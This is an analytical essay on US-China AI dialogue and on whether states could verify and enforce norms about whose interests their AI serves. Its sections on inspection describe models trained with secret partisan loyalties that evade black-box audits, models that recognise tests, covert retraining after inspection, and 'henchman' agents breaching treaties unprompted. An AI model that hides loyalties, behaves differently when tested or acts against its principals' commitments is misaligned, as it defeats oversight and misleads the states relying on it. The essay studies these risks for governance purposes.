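The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, after Trump and Xi agreed to them in Beijing in May. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries had held none for two years. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, a Chinese spokesperson said that the two countries should make AI serve "the common well-being of the international community". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, instead described a protocol that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

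Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and finds "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments called the result stability, but Washington presented it as a set of deals and Beijing as a doctrine.

The first session took place in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Days later, at their Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the channel for AI incidents.

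Their governments then published different versions of the agreement. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House claimed the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's text kept "artificial intelligence" throughout, as etnet's *美國將「人工智能」改稱「超級智能」，中國外交部：尊重有關提法* (2026) notes. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson, asked about the difference, said Beijing respected the American choice of term. China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of what Xi had said, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*.

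The name matters little in everyday use, but a treaty would need a definition. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, while most researchers use it only for systems far beyond human ability. A rule for superintelligence in the researchers' sense would cover no AI in use today. The two governments will probably find it harder to agree on whom the technology should serve if they cannot agree on what to call it.

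The two versions were close in substance. Both described an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents and another round of talks in or by November. Neither mentioned whom AI should be loyal to or defined an incident.

### What an incident is

Several people have suggested what should count as an AI incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that the channel would likely be used when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes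 accidents during research from deliberate attacks.

Some Chinese commentators want more than a telephone line. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary with sources close to the Chinese negotiators, proposed that the two sides begin the November round with a shared scale of risks. They would then decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to do so, which would be a form of enforcement. The commentary also called for more countries to have a voice, because people everywhere will bear the consequences.

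Bessent's aims were more limited. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions, because the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

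### What came of the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China, in its account of the meeting, promised greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

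The day after the meeting, Bessent told an interviewer about the understanding on military AI. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes him giving two versions of it. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An AI that chose a single drone target without human involvement might break only the first rule. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding appeared in no written statement from the talks, so nobody outside the room can say which version the leaders accepted. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

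In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more kinds of decision, but less has been put in writing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted by VOA, thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed the next official round, a separate event, for 27 November, again under the trade talks. Neither government appears to have announced a result by the end of the month. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

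Trump told his audience in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports Chan's view that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If Trump is willing to talk because he is confident in that lead, he may not want to give it up.

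### The case that it is all cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, it binds nobody, and nobody can check it. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin explained in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that such messages can still matter, but only when the sender's interests give the listener a reason to believe them.

In a prisoner's dilemma, state A gains if state B adopts the norm, whether A plans to adopt it too or to exploit B. A therefore has a reason to promise adoption either way, so B cannot infer A's plans from the promise.

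Promises may not work any better in a trust dilemma, as the mathematician Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. In the earlier example, if A plans to adopt, it gets 4 if B adopts and 0 if B does not. If A is afraid and plans to stay partisan, it gets 3 if B adopts and 1 if B does not. Either way, A does better if B adopts, so a frightened A would make the same promise as a trusting one.

People often believe such promises anyway. Gary Charness tested Aumann's argument in a laboratory experiment in 2000 and found that players who sent a message before choosing usually kept their word, and their partners usually trusted them. Partners were less trusting when the sender had secretly chosen before writing the message. A government that signs a declaration after its laboratories have begun training a partisan model is closer to this second case.

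The incident channel has a similar problem. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A government would call the intrusion an accident whether it had lost control of its agents or sent them on purpose.

The timing of the message can help, though. Suppose that half of such intrusions are accidents, and that a government reports an accident before the other side notices it 60 per cent of the time, while an attacker reports its intrusion early only 10 per cent of the time. An early report then raises the chance that the intrusion was an accident from 50 to 86 per cent. Without one, the chance falls to about 31 per cent, and a denial after discovery does not raise it because a government would issue one either way. An early report is believable because an attacker would lose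 surprise by making one.

None of the declarations requires a sacrifice of this kind. Governments that endorsed them could still build whatever AI they had planned, so even good compliance would not prove much. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states tend to comply well with international agreements largely because most agreements require little that the states would not have done anyway. The promise to serve humanity looks like such an agreement when compared with what the United States and China require at home.

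### The case that it is a first step

Talking helps more when two states want to make the same choice but have not yet decided which one. Suppose two states each get a payoff of 2 if they use the same definition of an AI incident and nothing if they use different ones. Each state then has reason to announce its definition truthfully, because a false announcement would lead the other to choose a different one. The US and China have been working on this kind of problem in their dialogue, and they can solve it without trusting each other's motives.

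Drafters have adopted definitions from non-binding texts into law before. In 2019 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on principles for AI, and in 2023 they revised their definition of an AI system. The Council of Europe convention and the European Union's AI Act both use almost the same definition. The Bletchley summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and China nominated an expert for it. The report gives officials who later negotiate a treaty at least some shared evidence to start from.

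A shared definition of serious incidents could also support a norm that bans only serious harm to outsiders. If Washington and Beijing agreed that an accidental attack on a hospital was serious enough to report, each would find it harder to dismiss a deliberate one as minor. Agreeing on a definition would be a small step, but arms control has sometimes started with steps that small.

The talks need institutions to get that far. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agencies must be able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. Otherwise the leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process". Triolo's condition that each government first make its own companies report incidents would be a good test of whether the talks are serious, because a government that wanted only to be seen meeting its rival would not bother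 to pass a law that burdens it at home.

But the first steps so far address safety and human control, and only indirectly support AI that weighs everyone's interests. A channel for reporting accidents deals with AI that does what nobody wanted. A partisan AI that picks option X does what its owner wanted, so its owner would have no incident to report. The two governments have made a modest start on accidents, but the cheap-talk reading better fits the evidence on whose interests AI will serve.

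The United States and China could discuss the national loyalties of their AI without a new institution. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Those requirements could include tests for national favouritism. Chinese rules already require developers to check for discrimination by nationality, and American officials test Chinese models for loyalty to the Communist Party. Each government could agree to run both kinds of test on its own country's models and publish the results. The tests would cover only the models that companies release, and each government would be tempted to choose questions that its own models pass.

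## Can a state check the loyalties of a rival's AI?

Neither government is likely to trust tests that the other sets for its own models, so each would want to test the other's models itself. It would also want to know that the model it tested is the one its rival uses. An inspector could try to establish four different things:

- that a large training run took place;
- what values the developer tried to give the system;
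- how the finished system behaves;
- that the system in use is the one the inspector examined.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), similarly separates verification of a system's behaviour, its use after release and the computing power behind it. A treaty that limits training runs depends mostly on whether inspectors can detect them, but a universalist norm depends on the other checks, such as those on behaviour and use, because a state can break it with a model of any size.

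### Why most proposals start with computing power

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin School, is the fullest study of the subject. It concentrates on the specialised chips that AI needs. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them and attach monitoring equipment, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Harack and colleagues argue that agreements last longer when they govern sources of power, such as coal and steel, than when they govern tanks. They therefore favour rules about which models a state may create over rules about how it uses them.

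According to a 2025 estimate, a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. Verification of AI in weapons would probably remain limited even after five years of effort.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical methods did not work yet, but that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) concluded that states could not confidently check compliance with rules on large-scale AI without much more research.

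An inspector can't learn the weight an AI gives to outsiders, w, by counting chips. Harack and colleagues allow for rules about a model's behaviour and describe ways to confirm that a data centre is running an approved model, but they leave open what those rules would require. To check loyalties, inspectors could use much of the same equipment, but they would have to add their own tests.

### A possible inspection

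Suppose the United States and China have agreed on equal weight for all, and Chinese inspectors want to examine an American model. They could follow the design of Harack and colleagues, with paired test cases added:

1. The developer publishes the values it wants the model to have, with examples of how it should choose between Americans and foreigners.
2. The developer seals a record of the model, its training data and its standing instructions. It does this with a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from the files. The string does not reveal the files, but it stops matching if anyone changes them.
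3. The developer loads the model at a data centre that both governments have built and guard together. Computers there check the model against the sealed record.
4. The inspectors load test cases that the developer has never seen. Many come in pairs that differ only in which country is which. Only the results leave the site.
5. Monitoring equipment in ordinary American data centres computes the same kind of string from the models they run, so the inspectors can confirm that the sealed model is the one in use.

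A developer can publish any values it likes, so the inspectors would want to compare its statement with the training data. Harack and colleagues describe a "proof of training", which is evidence that particular data and methods produced a particular model. Inspectors could use such a proof to find data that taught the model to favour Americans, but not to confirm that even-handed data had the intended effect. Developers may not know what their own models value, as GPT-4o's apparent preference for Japanese lives suggests.

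Companies and governments have already tried part of this procedure. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants could all inspect a piece of code and then run it on one another's private data without seeing that data. Similar methods rely on security features in recent commercial chips. Harack thinks these are probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not count on them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. It is also unclear whether two rival powers could build a shared data centre that both trusted.

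### What swapping the names can measure

Suppose an AI can restore power to either 10,000 American homes or 20,000 Chinese homes, and in a second case the numbers are reversed. An AI that gives everyone equal weight restores power to the 20,000 homes both times, while one that counts only Americans chooses the American homes both times.

This pair would miss milder favouritism. An American AI with w = 0.6 counts 20,000 Chinese homes as 12,000, so it also helps the larger group both times. If the foreign gain is g times the gain at home, the AI's choice shows only whether w is above 1/g. Inspectors can measure w by varying g until the AI's choice changes. For example, with 10,000 American homes against 12,000 Chinese ones, an AI with w = 0.6 would reveal its favouritism by choosing the American homes.

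Swapping two countries can also change facts that affect the right answer. An oil embargo does more harm to a country that imports most of its oil, so an impartial AI could reasonably give different advice about an embargo on China and one on the United States. Inspectors can avoid this by inventing cases and stating every relevant fact, but such cases look less like the AI's ordinary work.

### How many tests would be enough

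Suppose an AI favours its owner in 1 per cent of the cases that inspectors might choose, and that one such case is enough to expose it. Each random test then has a 99 per cent chance of missing the bias. The chance that 300 tests all miss it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent. A rarer bias takes more tests to find:

| How often the AI favours its owner | Chance that 300 tests miss it | Chance that 3,000 tests miss it |
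|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 100 | 5% | almost 0 |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 74% | 5% |
| Only in a crisis that the tests never reproduce | 100% | 100% |

Running more tests on ordinary cases does not help detect a bias that appears only in a crisis. Suppose inspectors initially put the chance that the AI is impartial at 50 per cent, the chance that it favours its owner in 1 per cent of ordinary cases at 25 per cent, and the chance that it does so only in a crisis at 25 per cent. If it passes 300 tests, they should raise the chance that it is impartial to about 66 per cent, but even a million passes would raise it only to about 67 per cent.

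Language models are also inconsistent, so a single odd answer may not be evidence of bias. Suppose an impartial model favours America in 2 per cent of pairs and China in another 2 per cent, by chance, while a biased model favours America in 3 per cent and China in 2 per cent. In 300 pairs, the biased model would favour America about nine times and China about six, a difference that could easily be luck. Inspectors would need nearly 5,000 pairs to keep the chances of missing the bias and of making a false accusation down to 5 per cent each. A computer can run that many, but people would have to write enough realistic cases.

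### Looking for loyalties that researchers have planted

Researchers have tested auditing methods by giving models secret loyalties and then trying to find them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help one politician. The models were meant to do this only when a user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of conversations that met this condition, and almost never when the researchers substituted another politician.

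They then tried five ways of questioning the models from the outside, collecting 30 responses for each combination of method and model. The results depended on what the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knows | Responses that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| The model may have a hidden aim | 0% |
| It may have a secret loyalty | 0% |
| What triggers the loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% |
| Whom the loyalty serves, but not what triggers it | 0–17%, depending on the method and model |

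The last row describes the position of an inspector examining a rival's AI, because it is obvious whom a partisan system would serve. If each attempt succeeded 17 per cent of the time, 30 attempts would almost certainly expose the loyalty. But only one combination reached that rate, and when four further versions of the model are included, 22 of the 35 combinations still revealed nothing.

Lamerton and Roger also tested whether swapping one politician's name for another's would expose a model's loyalty. When the auditors knew both the politician and the trigger, 18 per cent of one model's responses exposed the loyalty, compared with 4 to 8 per cent when other politicians' names were substituted. When the auditors knew the politician but not the trigger, an automated audit found no meaningful difference. A swap test may therefore fail unless inspectors can guess what triggers the loyalty.

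A state could look for the trigger by testing many combinations of beneficiary and trigger, perhaps with 20 automated audits of each. Lamerton and Roger think a broad search would take too much computing power. A great power might still be able to run the 40,000 audits needed to cover 1,000 crises and two countries, but the search would fail if the right crisis was not on the list.

Access to the training data helped more. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate 100 samples from each dataset for signs of trouble. When one-eighth of the data taught the loyalty, five of the seven samples with the highest rating came from that eighth. When only one thirty-second did, one of the three samples with the highest rating came from that portion. The researchers warn that more sophisticated developers might get past this kind of screening.

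Lamerton and Roger did not examine the models' internal workings. In the earlier *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

Neither experiment reproduces an inspection between states. A national loyalty in a leading model might be much subtler than encouragement of political violence, although a government could put far more effort into looking for it. Still, the results suggest that inspectors need to see more than a model's answers.

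### When a model recognises a test

Tests are less informative if a model can recognize them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and conversations. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. People scored 0.92. Anthropic reported later that year that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested.

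Suppose an AI recognises half of the inspectors' tests and always acts impartially in those. Then only 150 of 300 tests can reveal a bias, and the chance of missing one that appears in 1 per cent of cases rises from 5 to 22 per cent. If the AI recognises every test, inspectors who find no bias learn nothing about how it behaves the rest of the time. The developer might not know this is happening, so even an honest government could give false assurances about its AI.

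Inspectors could examine the AI's real work instead. Harack and colleagues suggest that data centres could seal records of the AI's exchanges, and inspectors could then check a random sample. The AI would have finished the work before anyone chose which records to examine. But those records may contain state secrets, and they will show how the AI behaves in a crisis only if there has already been one.

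### Inspection as a security risk

Closer inspections may also reveal more that has nothing to do with the norm. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Katzke and Futerman describe it as a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough for each side to trust the other to comply, but if they reveal too much, a state may prefer an arms race to exposing its weaknesses.

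In the original prisoner's dilemma, each state gains 2 from joint adoption. If an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating reduced a state's security by more than that, the state would reject the norm even if it expected its rival to comply.

Harack and colleagues give two historical examples of the problem. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers could use what they learnt about his security forces to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors might learn the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies.

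In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why nuclear inspections are a poor model for AI. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's conventional forces, because nuclear technology is largely separate from them, whereas the same AI model might serve a hospital, a bank and an air force. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect because it would be separate from the ordinary economy. Easier inspection would help states enforce a ban on superintelligence, but a universalist norm also has to cover AI already in use throughout the economy and the armed forces.

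Loyalty tests also reveal how an AI chooses when its owner's interests conflict with the rival's. If Chinese inspectors learnt exactly which harms to civilians an American military AI would refuse to cause, Chinese commanders could put their equipment near those civilians. The test cases are sensitive for China too, because they show which crises it is worried about. If the developer saw them in advance, it could train the model to pass those particular cases.

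Testing at a shared site would protect many of these secrets, because only the results would leave. But the results can themselves be sensitive, and the inspected state would need to be sure that a supposed loyalty test was not being used to find military weaknesses. Harack and colleagues suggest that neutral countries might get more access to private code and data than a rival would. Under their scheme, the inspected state could also refuse a test that seemed too revealing, but inspectors would have trouble telling a legitimate refusal from an attempt to hide a breach.

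### Secret systems and later changes

Even a perfect inspection covers only the systems that inspectors know about. A state can show that it has a universalist AI much more easily than that it has no other kind. Harack and colleagues suggest tracking computing power, since the more chips inspectors can account for, the fewer are left for secret work. Intelligence agencies can also look for undeclared data centres.

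These methods are better at catching a secret training run than a secret change of loyalties. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. The other 10,000 might be too few to train a leading model quickly, but they could be enough to retrain a copy of one, because small changes to a finished model take relatively little computing power. A state could therefore pass every inspection and still keep a partisan copy for emergencies.

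A state could also retrain the declared model after the inspectors left. The sealed record would expose the change only where monitoring equipment checked which model was running. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping all copies of the model at a small number of secure sites, or designing models that are extremely difficult to retrain. They report some success in early research on such models, but note that a safety problem discovered later would be hard to fix.

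Secret instructions from the operator could be enough to make the model partisan, so a state might not need to retrain it. Inspectors would therefore have to check the instructions too, and recheck them whenever they changed. That might be practical for a public chatbot, but an army at war would be unlikely to wait for its enemy to approve each change.

### Which norm is easiest to check

Equal weight is the easiest of the three norms to test under controlled conditions. If testers swap the two countries in a case and change nothing else, the AI should make the same choice, so a consistent difference is evidence of a breach. The governments don't have to agree on how many restored homes are worth one hospital bed, because both versions of the case offer the same benefits.

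A minimum weight is much harder to check because it allows some favouritism. If the minimum is w = 0.2, a compliant AI must help foreigners whenever their gain is more than five times the gain at home. An AI with w = 0.15 breaks the norm, but it still helps foreigners once their gain is more than about 6.7 times as large. Inspectors can catch it only in cases where the ratio falls between those two numbers, and the governments could easily disagree about the size of the gains in those cases.

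Under a ban on serious harm, inspectors can check whether an AI would cut off a hospital's power without having to measure w, provided the governments have agreed that this counts as serious. But the most important cases would arise in wars and other crises, which are hard to reproduce in a test, and would involve military systems that states are least willing to open to inspection.

One advantage of the ban is that many breaches outside the laboratory would be hard to miss. An AI could favour its own country's patients when choosing which medicines to develop, and foreigners might never find out. But if it cut off power to a foreign hospital, people there would notice immediately. Their government would still have to work out who was responsible, which is often difficult after a cyberattack, and it would learn of the breach only after people had suffered. The prospect of discovery would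 deter a state only if it expected to face consequences.

States could therefore apply different norms to different systems. They might require commercial models to give everyone's interests equal weight, since inspectors can test these models thousands of times with less risk to state secrets. For military AI, they might settle for a ban on serious harm and rely mainly on intelligence and evidence from incidents to detect breaches. The systems that rivals fear most would then be subject to the weaker norm, and a state might discover a breach only after its own people had been harmed.

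## What could make the commitment hold

No court or other authority can force the United States or China to keep the agreement, so each will keep it only as long as doing so serves its interests better than breaking it. The two states therefore have to enforce it against each other. If one catches the other running a partisan AI, its simplest response is to go back to partisan AI too.

### The value of the next round

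In a single prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But suppose the two states face the original table (5, 3, 1 and 0) every period, say once a year. Each adopts the norm as long as the other does, and stays partisan for good after the first breach. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

Let δ be how much a state values a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now. Keeping the agreement brings 3 in every period, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, or 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later period, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good when

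3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. Neither state needs to trust the other's motives. It only has to value next year at half of this year or more, and to believe that its rival does too.

If the victim takes n periods to notice, the cheat collects 5 in each of them. The condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 1/2, so slower discovery calls for more patience:

| Periods in which cheating pays before the victim responds | Lowest δ at which the agreement holds |
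|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

δ covers more than impatience, because a future payoff is also worth less if the contest may be over by then. A government that values next year at 0.9 of this year, but sees a 20 per cent chance that the contest will end first, has a δ of 0.72. It would keep the agreement if its rival could spot a breach within two years, but not if that took three.

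The threat is believable because a state whose rival has turned partisan does better by turning partisan too. But under a grim trigger cooperation never resumes, and tests of an AI's loyalties will sometimes wrongly indicate that an honest state has cheated. If that happened in 5 per cent of periods, the agreement would last only 20 periods on average. Under a milder rule, the states go back to partisan AI for two periods and then resume cooperating. If cheating is discovered promptly, the cheater gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two periods, so the rule works if δ + δ² is at least 1, or δ is at least about 0.62.

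Punishing in kind also requires each government to keep the ability to make its own AI partisan, which is the same ability it would need to cheat. A state that had permanently locked its AI's values would reassure its rival, but it could not respond in kind if the rival got around the lock on its own AI.

### When a cheat can win outright

All of this assumes that the victim is still able to respond. Suppose instead that a cheat has a probability p of winning outright before anyone punishes it, after which it gets 5 for ever. If it fails, it gets 1 for ever, as before. The agreement now holds only if

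δ(1 − p) ≥ 1/2.

At p = 0.3, δ must be at least 0.71 for the commitment to hold. Once p reaches 0.5, no amount of patience is enough, because a more patient state also places more value on a permanent victory. World dominance would presumably be worth more than 5 per period. If it were worth 21, even a state that valued the future as much as the present would cheat whenever p was above 0.1.

The threat of renewed rivalry is therefore most useful for the AI that states have now, whose advantages arrive gradually. The threat weakens as a decisive system comes within reach, just as restraint does in the repeated race that Abraham and colleagues modelled. States that want to rely on it would have to start early, and would need something else once a decisive system is close. Each of the other proposed means is meant to improve one part of the calculation.

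### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to make it impossible for any state to win outright. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that threatens to give one state a monopoly on power, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

Deterrence would work in stages. A state would first spy on its rival's AI projects, then use insiders or hackers to tamper with training data or covertly spoil a training run. If that failed, it would openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A government that expects this response has little reason to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think a moratorium could survive on promises alone: "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged".

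Sabotage lowers p, the chance that a cheat wins outright. If p is 60 per cent, no agreement can hold. If saboteurs could stop half of a cheat's wins, p would fall to 30 per cent and a δ of 0.71 would be enough for an agreement to hold.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because nobody can defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long. They propose to stabilise it by making the steps of escalation common knowledge, building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. Their precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable. The precedent is slightly awkward because the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

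MAIM assumes that each side can see how far the other has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's designers allow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two governments may well disagree about who is ahead. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that its systems were already compromised. MAIM also assumes that quiet sabotage stays possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became very hard to hack, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics by restating the premise that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent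 advantage. On that view, states will threaten sabotage anyway, and the useful question is how to make the threats less likely to end in war.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the nuclear comparison altogether. It argues that states will race to build AI even when they think the chance of catastrophe is high, because only the winner gets the prize and they regard certain defeat as worse than a risk of extinction that everyone shares. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses the same argument to model when states deploy. In simplified form, suppose that one side or the other will certainly deploy, that winning is worth V, and that deployment by either side brings both an expected loss of L. A state that deploys first gets V − L and a state that waits gets −L, so deploying first is better by V, however large L is. Tan calls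 the conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and concludes that even a serious accident would not deter them.

The shared danger cancels out only if waiting does nothing to stop the rival. If the rival would wait too, a state that waits escapes the loss, which is why a large enough danger can produce restraint in other models. Tan acknowledges this difference from the paper by Abraham and colleagues, which studies the choice before a race begins, while he takes the rival's acceleration as given. The objection also has less force against sabotage than against shared ruin. Sabotage hurts only the state whose project it hits, so the harm doesn't cancel out. It resembles one of Tan's remedies, a liability that falls on whoever deploys. It's hard to imagine anyone collecting damages from a superpower, so sabotage may be the nearest equivalent. But the essay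 is right about a leader that believes it can finish before anyone strikes, because such a state has nothing to fear from either threat.

Sabotage can enforce a limit on computing power much better than it can enforce a rule about whose interests an AI serves. A forbidden training run needs a large building full of chips, and destroying the building ends the breach. A state can make an AI partisan without a large training run, and the model may sit in the same data centres that serve hospitals and banks. Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare centres that only run everyday services. Few governments would risk a war because an AI gave their citizens too little weight, so the threat of sabotage would not be credible enough to deter cheating. If each side were known to tamper covertly with the other's training data, a state caught with a biased AI could also claim that its accuser had planted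 the bias.

### Benefits for states that comply

A state can also be given technology in return for complying. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a bargain between a leader in AI and a laggard. The laggard gives up its attempt to build transformative AI. In return, each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, sharing stops and the race begins. Under the bargain, the leader gets a safe victory, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

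The bargain can hold if the leader shares technology with the laggard instead of paying it cash. With cash payments, the gap between them keeps growing, so the leader has less and less to fear from a race and will eventually stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and quits while it still has a chance, so the leader stops even earlier, and the bargain can unravel before it starts. Sharing technology keeps the laggard able to race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word. *The IAEA Solution* also finds that, for some parameter values, the bargain survives even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, because that research costs money and an accident would expose it.

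Whether the bargain works can depend on the size of the lead. In one of the examples, each state's technology is a count of discoveries, and the bargain works only when the leader is exactly two ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader has too little to fear.

When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm of losing the race from 4 to 1 in that example, the laggard accepted the bargain whatever the gap between the two sides, but the leader always refused because it no longer feared losing enough to share. A universalist norm that made each side's AI look after the loser would reduce the same harm. This would calm the race but also weaken the leader's motive to share in return for restraint.

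Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states that did not have it. Those states refused to accept a permanent division without something in return, and won two articles that protect and promote their access to civilian nuclear technology. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. The bargain's contribution to this is uncertain. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, but also evidence that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. American security guarantees also kept some states from building a bomb.

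States can withdraw a benefit in response to any offence, so this method could punish a breach of the commitment on AI loyalties. Suppose each state receives an extra 1 per period until it is caught cheating. If cheating is discovered after three periods, the lowest δ at which the agreement holds falls from 0.79 to 0.74. States must be able to withhold the benefit in small amounts, as they can with access to the newest models, because a state may hesitate to end a whole partnership over a slight bias.

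But this discipline binds the laggard more than the leader. The leader can punish the laggard with little loss to itself, while the laggard can only respond by racing, which is useless once the leader has won. Similarly, Tan expects inspections to slow a race during development but become unstable near the end, when one side could break out. He suggests stabilizing that stage by sharing the prize. Universalist AI is one way to share it, but not if the winner has broken its promise to build such AI. Sharing would survive cheating only if it happened in advance, for example by giving the other side working models and the chips to run them.

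### AI that obeys treaties

A different approach is to build the agreement into the AI. In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues introduced the idea of AI agents that obey human laws, and Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi later applied it to treaties, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). *Treaty-Following AI* describes agents that loyally follow their state's orders unless an order would breach a treaty the state has designated.

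Maas and Olasunkanmi worry partly about agents that break treaties without being told to. A "henchman" agent, loyal to its government and indifferent to law, might violate an agreement whenever it judged that its government would benefit. The other side couldn't tell whether the government had intended the breach and would probably assume it had. Government employees sometimes refuse orders to break a treaty, leak them to the press or worry about being prosecuted later, but an AI agent has none of these restraints unless someone builds them in. If states did, inspectors might not have to watch each agent so closely, and promises to share future benefits might become almost irrevocable.

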